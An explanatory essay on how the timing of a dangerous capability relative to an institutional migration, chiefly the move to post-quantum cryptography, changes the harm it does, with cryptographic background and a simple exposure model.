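# When a Dangerous Capability Arrives Relative to Institutional Transitions

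## The timing claim and the background it needs

In early December 2026, the rival AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The world was already replacing older encryption with a newer kind. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had reported a year earlier in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used the newer kind. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that US security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organisations to finish the replacement sooner.

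A migration is the replacement of one technical standard or practice by another across a whole system of independent organisations. The timing claim is that how much harm a dangerous capability does depends on whether it arrives before, during or after a migration. A capability arrives when attackers can first use it. Suppose someone learns to break a widely used encryption method. If nobody has built a successor yet, every user is vulnerable and has no replacement to adopt. Halfway through a migration, the users who have switched are safe from that attack, and the rest have a successor they can adopt. Once every user has switched, the attack exposes little except old recordings of data encrypted with the broken method.

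Part of this claim is close to arithmetic, since fewer users of a weak system means fewer victims. The open questions are how large the effect is and whether the migration would have happened without the attack. If organisations mostly move only after an attack has frightened them, a later attack produces a later migration, and the claim is much weaker. It is also weaker if the holders of the most valuable secrets tend to move last, or if most of the damage falls on messages that attackers recorded years earlier, which no later migration can protect. Some capabilities may also break the new method instead of the old one. Whether the claim holds matters for differential development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

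### What the cryptographic methods do

Opening a bank's website uses every cryptographic method that matters here. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can unscramble it. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver use the same key. The most common symmetric method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses keys of at least 128 bits. That allows at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so an attacker who could only guess would never finish trying them. If someone found a much better method, eavesdroppers could read the passwords and account numbers sent over the connection.

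The browser and the bank have had no previous contact, so they use key agreement to settle on a shared key while others listen. In its oldest form, Diffie–Hellman, both sides work with remainders. Suppose the public numbers are 29 and 2. The browser picks a secret number, 5, computes 2⁵ = 32, and sends the remainder after division by 29, which is 3. The bank picks 12, computes 2¹² = 4,096, and sends the remainder, 7. The browser then raises 7 to the power 5, the bank raises 3 to the power 12, and both get the remainder 16, because both have in effect computed 2 to the power 5 × 12. A listener has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7, but needs the 5 or the 12 to reach 16. Finding the power from the remainder is called the discrete logarithm problem. Trial and error solves it easily for numbers this small, but nobody has published a way to solve it for numbers of six hundred digits on an ordinary computer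 in a reasonable time.

Anyone who can solve the problem gets the shared key and can read the whole conversation. An adversary can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have the means. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this strategy, usually called "harvest now, decrypt later", in *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are already doing this, according to Matishak and Martin. However, storing vast amounts of data for decades is expensive, and *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes that the attack is likely to be worthwhile only for very high-value information.

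Encryption keeps a message private, but showing who sent it takes a digital signature. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that produces the signature and a public key that anyone can use to check it. Phones check signatures before installing an update to make sure it came from the manufacturer. An attacker who breaks the signature method can impersonate the signer or pass off altered software as genuine. The damage starts mainly when attackers gain this ability, because a new forgery cannot affect checks made in the past, whereas breaking a key agreement also exposes messages recorded earlier. Equipment that will trust the same key for decades is a partial exception, because its owners have to consider forgery long before it becomes possible. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists "Trust Now, Forge Later" beside the harvesting threat.

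Signing a large file directly would be slow, so the signer first shrinks it with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, describe what users need from such a function, including pre-image resistance and collision resistance. Pre-image resistance means that nobody should be able to work back from a fingerprint to an input that produces it. Collision resistance means that nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Collisions are much easier to find. SHA-1, an older hash function, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Guessing an input that matches a particular fingerprint takes about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, but finding any matching pair takes only about 2⁸⁰, for the same reason that a room of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday.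 An attacker who can find collisions with a practical amount of computation can prepare a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, persuade someone to sign the harmless one, and attach that signature to the other.

The browser can now check the bank's signature against the bank's public key, but it still needs to know that the key belongs to the bank. It learns this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a company that browser makers trust (a certificate authority), that a given public key belongs to a given web address. Browsers come with a list of the authorities' public keys. If attackers can forge an authority's signature, they can issue themselves a certificate in the bank's name, sit between the customer and the bank, and read or alter all the traffic without the customer seeing anything unusual.

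### The quantum threat and the post-quantum methods

Key agreement and signatures both belong to public-key cryptography, and the traditional public-key methods rest on just two hard problems, the discrete logarithm and factoring. Factoring is the basis of RSA, a widely used method. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* estimates that an ordinary computer would need billions of years to factor a large enough number, while a sufficiently capable quantum computer would need days or even hours.

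A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Such a machine is unusually good at finding hidden repetition, which can be used to factor numbers. NIST explains the threat more simply, by imagining the machine sifting through all the possible factors at once, but this makes the danger sound broader than it is, since no encryption would survive a computer that could try every answer at once. To see how repetition helps with factoring, consider the number 15. When the powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With some retries and a little extra arithmetic, the same method works for much larger numbers, but for a number of six hundred digits the pattern is far too long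 for an ordinary computer to step through. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the length of the pattern without stepping through it, and how a similar method solves discrete logarithms.

Symmetric encryption and hash functions have no known pattern of this kind. The NCSC therefore expects AES with keys of at least 128 bits, and modern hash functions such as SHA-256, to remain usable. Nobody is known to have a quantum computer that threatens the other algorithms. In July 2026, Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at NIST, described existing machines as much too small and unstable. Estimates of when a large enough machine will exist range from a few years to a few decades.

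Post-quantum cryptography does the same jobs with different mathematics, using methods that run on ordinary computers and aim to resist quantum ones. Most of the first standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but extremely hard in hundreds if you have only an awkward description of the grid. A key can supply a convenient description that makes the problem easy again. NIST published three standards in 2024: ML-KEM for setting up shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions instead of lattices.

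Nobody has proved that the problems underlying the new methods are hard, so confidence in them comes from years of failed attacks. NIST aimed to offer more than one algorithm for each use in case one proved vulnerable. Some organisations also use a hybrid scheme, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both. The new methods also tend to take up more space. According to Barker and colleagues, an ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, about six times the size of an RSA signature of similar strength. The extra size matters on a slow network or a small chip.

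Quantum computers were the reason for this migration, but replacing the old mathematics also removes any other weakness specific to it. The US government could therefore respond to the AI companies' discoveries by speeding up a programme it had already begun.

### Software vulnerabilities and patches

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a particular program that lets an attacker do something its programmers never intended. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of 100 characters and fail to check the length. A longer name then spills into the neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to insert instructions for the computer to run. A patch is a change to the code that corrects the mistake.

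A weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even carefully written ones. A vulnerability usually affects one program and the products that include it, and each owner is exposed until they install the patch. Some phones update overnight, while some factory controllers have run the same code since they were installed. Each patch therefore starts a small migration, which often takes days or months, whereas a change of encryption takes decades. This makes vulnerabilities a useful second test of the timing claim, with far more cases to examine.

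### Why a migration takes years

NIST estimates that full adoption of a new cryptographic standard takes 10 to 20 years, but some transitions take longer. Barker and colleagues count 23 years for the move from Triple DES, itself a stopgap, to AES. They measure from the publication of the AES standard in 2001 until NIST disallowed Triple DES in 2024. The post-quantum migration is larger because it replaces every traditional public-key method at once. The NSA compares it to replacing every lock in a city that is still operating.

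Much of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order. NIST asked for candidate algorithms in 2016, accepted 69 for examination, and gave cryptographers several years to attack them before it published the final standards. The engineers who maintain the internet's protocols, the shared rules for how computers communicate, also have to specify how two computers will exchange the new keys. In *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* (March 2025), the NCSC expected final standards for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, in about 2027. Vendors and their customers have good reason to wait for each step, because a product that follows a draft may not work with products that follow the final version. The NCSC advised organisations to run live systems only on final standards.

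Organisations then have to buy the result, and large ones often do not know where they use cryptography, because their systems grew haphazardly over many years. The NCSC allows them two to three years to find out and draw up a plan, another two to three for the most urgent changes, and until 2035 to finish. Waiting until equipment is due for replacement costs less, but it makes the pace of the migration depend on the age of the equipment. Governments have some influence through their own purchases. New acquisitions for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

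The need for compatibility slows migration further. Two computers can communicate securely only if they share a method, so a bank that switched off the old one on the first day would lock out every customer with an old phone. Most organisations therefore run both for a while. During that time, an attacker who can interfere with the start of a connection may be able to push the two sides back onto the old method, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. Organisations must therefore disable the old method as well as add the new one, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in its report on Cloudflare's plans. They are fully protected only after withdrawal, when they stop accepting the old method even from those who have not migrated.

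Certificates are harder to change than key agreement. A browser and a website can start using a new form of key agreement as soon as both support it. A new kind of certificate also involves the authorities that issue certificates, the operators of the public logs that record them, and the providers of lists of cancelled certificates. Nobody is in charge of all these organisations. In March 2025 the NCSC reported that they had not yet agreed on how to put post-quantum signatures into web certificates while staying compatible with older components.

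Some equipment cannot switch to the new methods at all. Barker and colleagues point out that many devices have a fixed RSA key size, so an owner who needs a larger key has to replace the whole device. Industrial sensors can be even harder to deal with. The NCSC warns that they may have too little computing power for the new methods, be hard for engineers to reach, or be part of a larger product whose designers never expected them to be replaced. Manufacturers can avoid some of these problems through cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another quickly and without rebuilding the system, but they have to build it in before the device leaves the factory.

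## What counts as arriving before, during or after a migration

A migration takes years, and a new attack can also take years to pass from the person who discovers it to the people who would misuse it. Saying that an attack came "during" a migration is therefore ambiguous. The attack's arrival could mean its discovery or its first use, and the migration could be that of web browsers or of factory equipment. It is also unclear whether the attack breaks the old system or its replacement.

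### The stages of a migration

A migration has six stages, which differ in what users can do if the old system breaks.

| Stage | What begins it | What users can do if the old system breaks | Post-quantum example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | People come to depend on the old system | Disconnect, or accept the risk | Shor's algorithm appeared in 1994, with no agreed successor to RSA |
| Choice | A standards body asks for candidates | Gamble on a candidate that few people have tested | NIST's call in 2016 |
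| Standard | The standards body publishes a final specification | Press vendors for products | NIST's first three standards in 2024 |
| Roll-out | Products reach users | Install the replacement | More than half of Cloudflare's human web traffic by late 2025 |
| Withdrawal | Operators stop accepting the old system | Nothing more, if they have already switched | NIST's cut-off after 2035 |
| Remnant | Most operators have withdrawn the old system | Replace or isolate the last equipment | Devices that cannot run the new methods |

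"Before" a migration covers the stages in which users have nothing to install, "during" covers roll-out, and "after" begins with withdrawal of the old system. These labels are coarse, since a break of RSA in either 1995 or 2020 would have come before the migration, even though by 2020 cryptographers had spent several years testing possible successors.

The stages also overlap. In May 2026, almost two years after issuing its first post-quantum signature standards, NIST published a report on the second round of a contest for additional ones. Roll-out happens in layers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's timetable for the change, separately covers network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, certificate infrastructure and applications. A connection is protected only when every layer it depends on has changed.

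Withdrawal is the hardest stage to assign a date to. NIST will first deprecate the old public-key methods and then disallow them, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reported. The consultancy Encryption Consulting explains that a deprecated method is discouraged but still permitted with restrictions, whereas systems that follow NIST's rules may not use a disallowed one. NIST changed the details while organisations were planning. The 2024 draft would have deprecated shorter keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that the final version applies that date to RSA and elliptic-curve methods at every approved key size.

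The US government's most sensitive systems have earlier deadlines. A June 2026 executive order requires them to use post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, as reported in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). The US government therefore has three different dates for what people call a single migration. None of these deadlines binds private operators, so each decides for itself when to switch off the old method.

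Hybrids should count as migrated even though they keep the old method running alongside the new one, because an attacker who breaks only the old half gains nothing. Ivezic reports that the final timetable leaves a way to use hybrid key agreement.

### The dates of an attack

An attack has a history of its own, with five dates that may fall many years apart:

- **Discovery:** someone first works out the method.
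- **Private possession:** a company, government or criminal group holds the method without telling anyone else.
- **Public knowledge:** the method is published, or defenders learn enough to act.
- **Practical attack:** someone can run the method on real systems with equipment that exists, at a price they can pay.
- **Cheap and widespread use:** ordinary criminals can run it too.

These dates need not come in this order. Shor presented his method publicly more than thirty years ago, and nobody is yet known to have a machine that can run it against real keys. An intelligence agency, by contrast, might use a working attack for years before anyone else learns of it.

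A capability arrives when the attack becomes practical. That date differs between attackers, so a statement about arrival has to name the attacker. Suppose a replacement reaches users in 2025 and operators withdraw the old method in 2035. An intelligence agency discovers an attack on the old method in 2022 and can run it by 2027. An academic publishes the same attack in 2031, and criminals can afford to use it in 2037. Someone could truthfully say that the attack came before, during or after the migration, depending on which date they used. The agency can read the traffic of everyone who has not switched by 2027, while the criminals can read only that of the few who still use the old method in 2037.

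A head start is the date on which attackers can first use a weakness minus the date on which defenders learn of it, so it can be negative. In the same example, defenders learn of the attack in 2031, which gives them a head start of six years on the criminals and minus four years on the agency.

The date of public knowledge also matters because defenders can only respond to what they know, so publication may start a migration long before the attack works. The post-quantum migration exists because cryptographers knew from Shor's algorithm of an attack that nobody could yet carry out. If Shor had kept the method secret until someone built a large quantum computer, the practical attack would have come on the same date, but the migration would have been less advanced.

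A later arrival is safer only if the attack breaks the old system. Such an attack has fewer potential victims as users switch, whereas an attack on the replacement has more as users switch without a hybrid. A flaw in a lattice method would have done little harm in 2018, when NIST could have dropped the candidate, but would do far more once most of the internet relied on that method.

### Three hard cases

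Someone may discover a flaw before a migration that attackers can use only after it. The quantum attack may be such a case, if the first capable machine appears after 2035. A flaw's arrival date, when attackers can first use it, is a better guide than its discovery date to the harm done to live systems, since an attacker in 2040 could not use the flaw against a bank that had withdrawn RSA in 2034.

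By contrast, a message sent under the old method belongs to the remnant from the moment an eavesdropper records it. If a hospital sends a patient's genetic data this way in 2027 and an eavesdropper stores it, an attack that arrives after the hospital has migrated its systems can still expose the data. Any account of the harm has to count this retroactive exposure separately.

A migration may also be complete in browsers and barely begun in industrial devices, a difference that an average hides. Suppose a water company has switched all of its 9,000 laptops but none of its 1,000 pump controllers. By device count, its migration is 90 per cent complete, yet someone who wants to cut off the water can still attack every pump. Measuring by traffic can be even more misleading, because a laptop sends far more data than a controller does. It makes sense to give each group of machines its own stage.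 An attack on the old method at that point would then count as arriving after the migration for the laptops and before it for the pumps.

A group's stage also depends on what its owners can install. If a controller has too little memory to run the standard NIST has published, its owner has no replacement yet. Encryption Consulting points out that replacing embedded systems routinely takes years, and concludes that 2030 constrains most plans more than 2035 does. The firm sells migration services and has an interest in urgency, but its reasoning is sound for equipment with a long working life.

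The remaining difficulty is the downgrade attack, which forces upgraded machines back to the old method, as researchers once did with deliberately weakened "export" ciphers. A browser and a server that normally use the new method but still accept the old one remain vulnerable, even though they look migrated in traffic surveys.

Such machines have two migration dates, one for each kind of attacker. Once they use the new method by default, an eavesdropper can no longer record anything that breaking the old method would reveal. But an attacker who interferes with the connection can still try to force them back to the old method until they stop accepting it. Many protocols check that nobody has altered the opening messages, and to get past that check the attacker may have to break the old method within seconds, before the connection times out. An attack that takes a week of computing could expose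 years of recordings but be too slow to force a fallback. The ability to read recordings can therefore arrive well before the ability to force a fallback.

These distinctions make a claim about timing specific enough to test. For example, "the attack came during the migration" might become "criminals could first break the old key agreement in 2031, when most browsers had switched by default but most servers still accepted the old method".

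### State risks and step risks

Several established ideas also link danger to timing and are easily confused with the timing claim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book mainly about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as crossing a minefield. Bostrom points out that running across the minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

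People facing a state risk should try to leave the dangerous condition soon. For a step risk, how well people have prepared for the transition matters more than how long it takes, so delay helps if they use the time to prepare.

A migration involves both state risk and step risk. Once an attack on the old method has arrived, continuing to use that method is a state risk, because each extra month gives attackers more time to strike. Changing the method is a step risk, since engineers may introduce faults in the new software or the replacement may prove weak. Migrating faster reduces the state risk but may increase the step risk, which is one reason to use hybrids.

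Bostrom's distinction describes how a danger accumulates, whereas the timing claim is about when one event happens relative to the progress of another. Two attacks may create the same kind of state risk even if one arrives when every user is vulnerable and the other when a tenth are. The distinction alone gives no reason to expect them to do different amounts of harm, because it leaves out how far the migration had progressed when each arrived.

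### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, people can change the technology easily but do not know what harm it will do. "By the time these consequences are apparent," he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but so many other things depend on cars that change is difficult.

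Collingridge thought that attempts to improve prediction would fail. He recommended making "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where people can discover a mistake quickly, and where discovering and undoing it costs little. Cryptographic agility is an example. He also recommended keeping several options open, and NIST did something similar when it aimed for more than one algorithm for each use. Genus and Stirling argue that later writers cite his dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work.

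Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a gap in the argument. Corrigibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. If prediction is impossible, nobody can make that decision. Croy's answer was that we are neither ignorant nor certain about how most technologies will fail, and that experience gradually makes their failures more predictable. This fits cryptography well, since nobody can say when a particular cipher will fail, but designers have seen enough ciphers fail to know that being able to replace one is valuable.

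The dilemma and the timing claim differ in what has become entrenched. Collingridge was concerned with a harmful technology that people come to depend on. An attack on RSA can do enormous damage on its first day, even though nobody depends on the attack, because so many people depend on RSA. The dilemma does fit the choice of a replacement. While NIST is still comparing candidates, a flaw is easy to correct, but cryptographers have had less time to find it. After roll-out they may know much more about the method, but changing it would mean another migration.

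### The pacing problem

Lawyers have a related worry called the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, so some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules. Wallach and Marchant later added that rules rushed into place will probably be "obsolete by the time the ink dries".

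This problem is separable from the Collingridge dilemma, although writers sometimes merge the two. Even a legislature that worked instantly would not have known what to prohibit in 1908. Wallach has also called for "upstream" governance, meaning control before a technology becomes entrenched, which Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats as little more than a restatement of Collingridge.

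The pacing problem implies that delay makes matters worse, while the timing claim implies that delay can reduce the harm. If technology keeps accelerating and law keeps slowing, law will be further behind when a technology arrives two years later. A migration, however, has an end, and the gap narrows as it proceeds. If an attack on the old method arrives two years later, fewer users will be vulnerable, provided that people use those years to switch.

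The post-quantum migration also fits the pacing problem poorly, because the government acted before the danger arrived. The engineering may be slower than the policy here, since NIST warned that the federal deadlines "leave little margin", according to Coker. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends legal restraint on the grounds that technological forecasts are unreliable and that early legislation invites regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators. This objection to early action has less force when the flaw is already known. Shor's algorithm had shown that a large quantum computer could break RSA, so governments had to forecast only when someone would build one.

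### The adaptation buffer

The closest of these ideas to the timing claim comes from AI policy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the researcher Helen Toner starts from the fact that any given level of AI capability gets cheaper over time. The first model that could help a novice attack a power grid might need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a few years later a similar model might run on a gaming computer. Toner concludes that permanent restrictions on access would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. She proposes instead using the period between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its spread to everyone else to adapt, and calls this period an adaptation buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related argument for adaptation, that controlling which systems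 people build and spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private while openly available equivalents lag by months or years. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly, which lets defenders begin sooner, so the buffer can start before any model fully has the capability. In early 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices create known pathogens.

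A buffer may not give defenders a head start against every attacker. Toner is concerned with terrorists and other attackers who must wait for a capability to become widely available. A foreign intelligence service might build or steal it much earlier, so defenders could have a two-year buffer and no head start against their most capable opponent. The buffer can also vanish. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Cheap and widespread use would then begin almost as soon as someone discovered the technique.

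The larger difference is that the timing claim depends on what defenders can do with the time. If RSA's users had been warned in 1996 that an attack was two years away, they would have had no standard replacement to install. The same warning in 2024 would have let browser makers and large websites protect much of their traffic, but two years would have been too short for many industrial sensors. If the warning concerned a flaw in the new lattice methods, the best use of those two years might be to stop installing lattice methods alone and switch to hybrids.

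## How the arrival date changes exposure

A simple model puts numbers on what that time is worth. Suppose an attack breaks the old system. Let m(t) be the share of systems that have migrated by year t, so that 1 − m(t) is the share still vulnerable. Let v be the loss that attackers would cause in a year if every system were vulnerable. When a fifth of systems are vulnerable, the loss runs at v/5 a year. Exposure, counted as a loss, is the sum of these amounts from the arrival date T onwards:

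E(T) = v × ∫ (1 − m(t)) dt, from t = T onwards

The integral is the area under a graph of the vulnerable share against time, starting at T. Schneier (2000) described a similar idea for software flaws, the "window of exposure", in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. In a later essay on the mailing list Information Security News, he defined it as the area under a graph of danger against time. His graph climbs steeply once someone writes a tool that others can use. To account for that rise here, each group of attackers needs its own T and v, and the total exposure is the sum across the groups.

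### A ten-year migration at a fixed pace

Suppose that a tenth of all systems switch each year and that the attack does not affect this pace. The vulnerable share then falls in a straight line from 100 per cent in year 0 to zero in year 10, and the exposure is v times the triangular area under that line after the attack arrives. If the attack arrives in year 0, the exposure is ½ × 10 × 1 × v, or 5v. If it arrives in year 3, seven years remain and 70 per cent of systems are vulnerable, so the exposure is ½ × 7 × 0.7 × v, or 2.45v. The exposure falls to 1.25v for arrival in year 5 and 0.2v for year 8.

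An attack that arrives halfway through the transition does a quarter of the damage of one that arrives at the start, because half as many systems are vulnerable and the last of them switches in half the time.

Postponing the attack cuts a strip off the left edge of the triangle, as wide as the delay and as tall as the vulnerable share at that moment. A short delay therefore reduces exposure by v times the unmigrated share per year of delay, or dE/dT = −v(1 − m(T)). In year 3 the rate of reduction is 0.7v a year. A full year's delay from then removes slightly less, 0.65v, because the vulnerable share falls to 60 per cent during that year. In year 8 the rate is 0.2v a year.

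This result holds for a migration of any shape, as long as the attack does not change the migration's pace. If half of all systems have switched but the other half will take another twenty years, the exposure from an attack now is 5v, four times the figure for the halfway point of the ten-year migration. A short delay in the attack reduces exposure by the same amount in both cases, 0.5v per year, because the reduction depends only on how many systems are vulnerable at the time.

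Delaying an attack reduces exposure most early in the migration. Postponing it from year 0 to year 2 reduces exposure by 1.8v, nine times the reduction from preventing an attack that would have arrived in year 8. Exposure depends only on when the attack arrives relative to the migration, so if both slip by a year, exposure stays the same.

### When the attack changes the pace

At the other extreme, nobody migrates until the attack arrives, and then everyone takes ten years. The exposure is 5v whether the attack comes in year 0 or year 30. A later attack only postpones the loss, which has some value because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now.

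The 5v total applies only if users already have a replacement to install. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that broken cryptography has no quick fix without one. NIST took eight years to go from its call for post-quantum candidates to its first standards. If an attack had arrived on the day of the call, and NIST had worked no faster, users would have faced eight years at full exposure before a ten-year roll-out, or 13v in all. A later attack can therefore mean less exposure even if users ignore the danger until the last moment, as long as researchers and standards bodies prepare a replacement in the meantime.

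Most migrations probably fall between these extremes, with some organisations moving early and others waiting for a scare. If an attack arrives in year 5 of the ten-year migration and organisations respond by doubling their pace, the remaining half of systems switch in two and a half years instead of five, and the exposure falls from 1.25v to 0.625v. If defenders also have a two-year head start and double their pace from year 3, only 30 per cent of systems are still vulnerable in year 5, and the exposure falls to 0.225v.

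The head start reduces exposure so much because a smaller vulnerable share means both fewer systems at risk and less time needed to fix them all. If u is the vulnerable share at arrival and p is the share that switches each year afterwards, the exposure is v × u²/(2p). Halving the vulnerable share before arrival therefore cuts exposure to a quarter, while doubling the pace of switching afterwards cuts it in half.

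The same formula gives the value of delay when an attack changes the pace. If organisations migrate at one steady pace before the attack and another after it, a short delay saves, per year:

v × (share not yet migrated) × (pace before the attack ÷ pace after it)

In year 5 of the ten-year migration, the benefit of delaying the attack is 0.5v if the attack does not affect the pace of migration, 0.25v if it doubles the pace, and zero if nobody was migrating beforehand. Delay has less benefit when an attack would speed up migration, because organisations migrate more slowly during the delay than they would under attack. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how fast they would have migrated without an attack.

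### Equipment that never migrates

Real migrations leave some equipment behind, so some exposure continues after year 10, where the triangle ends. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) used three case studies to show that computers stay vulnerable long after a fix is available. Schneier observed that the danger from a software flaw never returns to zero.

The problem is worse when the weak method is built into the hardware. In December 2026, the NSA (2026) singled out the signatures that devices use to check their firmware (the basic software that runs a machine) and the hardware root of trust (the component whose checks the rest of the device relies on). Both may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

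If some old systems stay in use forever, the exposure has no limit, so the calculation needs a date by which the last one is out of service. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems cannot migrate and stay in service until year 30, while the rest follow the ten-year schedule. An attack in year 8 then causes exposure of 1.29v instead of 0.2v, and the systems that cannot migrate account for 1.1v of it. Delaying the attack by a year would reduce the exposure to about 1.1v, whereas replacing all of those systems by year 10 would reduce it to 0.29v. Late in a migration, finding and removing old equipment can reduce exposure much more than a short delay.

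### Harvest now, decrypt later

The assumption so far that each system is safe from the day it switches is roughly right for signatures, but secrets sent before the switch can still be exposed. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an eavesdropper records encrypted traffic and decrypts it once the capability arrives. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) points out that an eavesdropper needs only network access and storage to begin.

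Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, simulated the whole attack on four common internet protocols. They had no quantum computer, so they altered the software to reveal the private numbers such a machine would recover. Using only those numbers and the recorded traffic, they rebuilt the session keys and decrypted the contents every time.

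They also estimated that, at cloud prices, storing 1 per cent of a year's internet traffic costs about $1.1 billion a year, and storing all of it costs about $107 billion. These figures exclude the cost of intercepting the traffic, which may be large. They also cover only one year's recordings, so an archive that grew for a decade would cost much more. Magnetic tape would be cheaper, at a one-off $5.25 per terabyte. Blanco-Romero and colleagues consider even full capture affordable for the richest states, which is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's view that harvesting makes sense only for very valuable information. This disagreement matters less if an agency knows which conversations it wants, because it doesn't need to record the rest.

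### Mosca's inequality

The standard rule for deciding when to migrate secrets is an inequality from the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let x be how long the information must stay secret, y how long migration will take, and z how long until the attack arrives. If x + y > z, some secrets will come out too early. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep long-term secrets need to migrate even earlier than others.

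If migration takes ten years, the last message under the old method will be sent ten years from now. If that message must stay secret for another ten years, it is sensitive until year 20. An attack that arrives in year 15 could therefore expose it while it is still sensitive, even though the migration finished five years earlier.

*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) sets the deadline for protecting a secret at the date a quantum attack arrives minus the number of years it must stay secret. If the attack arrives in 2040, a medical record that must stay private for thirty years needed protection by 2010.

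The inequality requires a value for z, the least certain of its three terms. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 26 experts, which put the chance of a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption at 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's inference that the weaknesses found by AI companies can be exploited without a quantum computer. He reasoned that a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in building the machines, and the NSA had mentioned no such advance. If he is right, z could be much shorter than the survey suggests. At z = 0, the inequality is true of every secret, so it no longer helps anyone decide what to protect first.

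### How many secrets an attack would reveal

The inequality gives a yes or no answer, but we can also use the model to calculate how much traffic is exposed. In the ten-year migration example, if everything sent must stay secret for ten years and an eavesdropper records all of it, an attack that arrives in year 3 exposes 9.55 years' worth of traffic that is still sensitive. Recordings more than ten years old no longer matter. Seven years of the exposed traffic comes from before the migration began, when all traffic was vulnerable. The three years since then add only 2.55 years' worth, because some users had switched.

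Attackers can also read vulnerable messages sent after the attack arrives. The table counts both, in years' worth of total traffic.

| Attack arrives in | Recordings still sensitive | Vulnerable traffic sent afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 9.55 | 2.45 | 12 |
| Year 5 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Year 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Year 15 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Year 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as for live systems attacked ten years earlier. An attack in year 15 exposes 1.25 years' worth of secrets, just as an attack in year 5 causes a loss of 1.25v to live systems. The secrecy life has the same effect as moving the attack earlier, which restates Mosca's point.

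Starting a transition earlier and moving faster reduces the exposure of live systems much more than that of secrets. In the earlier example, a two-year head start and a doubled pace cut the exposure of live systems in year 5 by 82 per cent, from 1.25v to 0.225v. The same changes cut the total exposure of secrets by only 12 per cent, from 10 years' traffic to about 8.8, because most of the recordings already exist.

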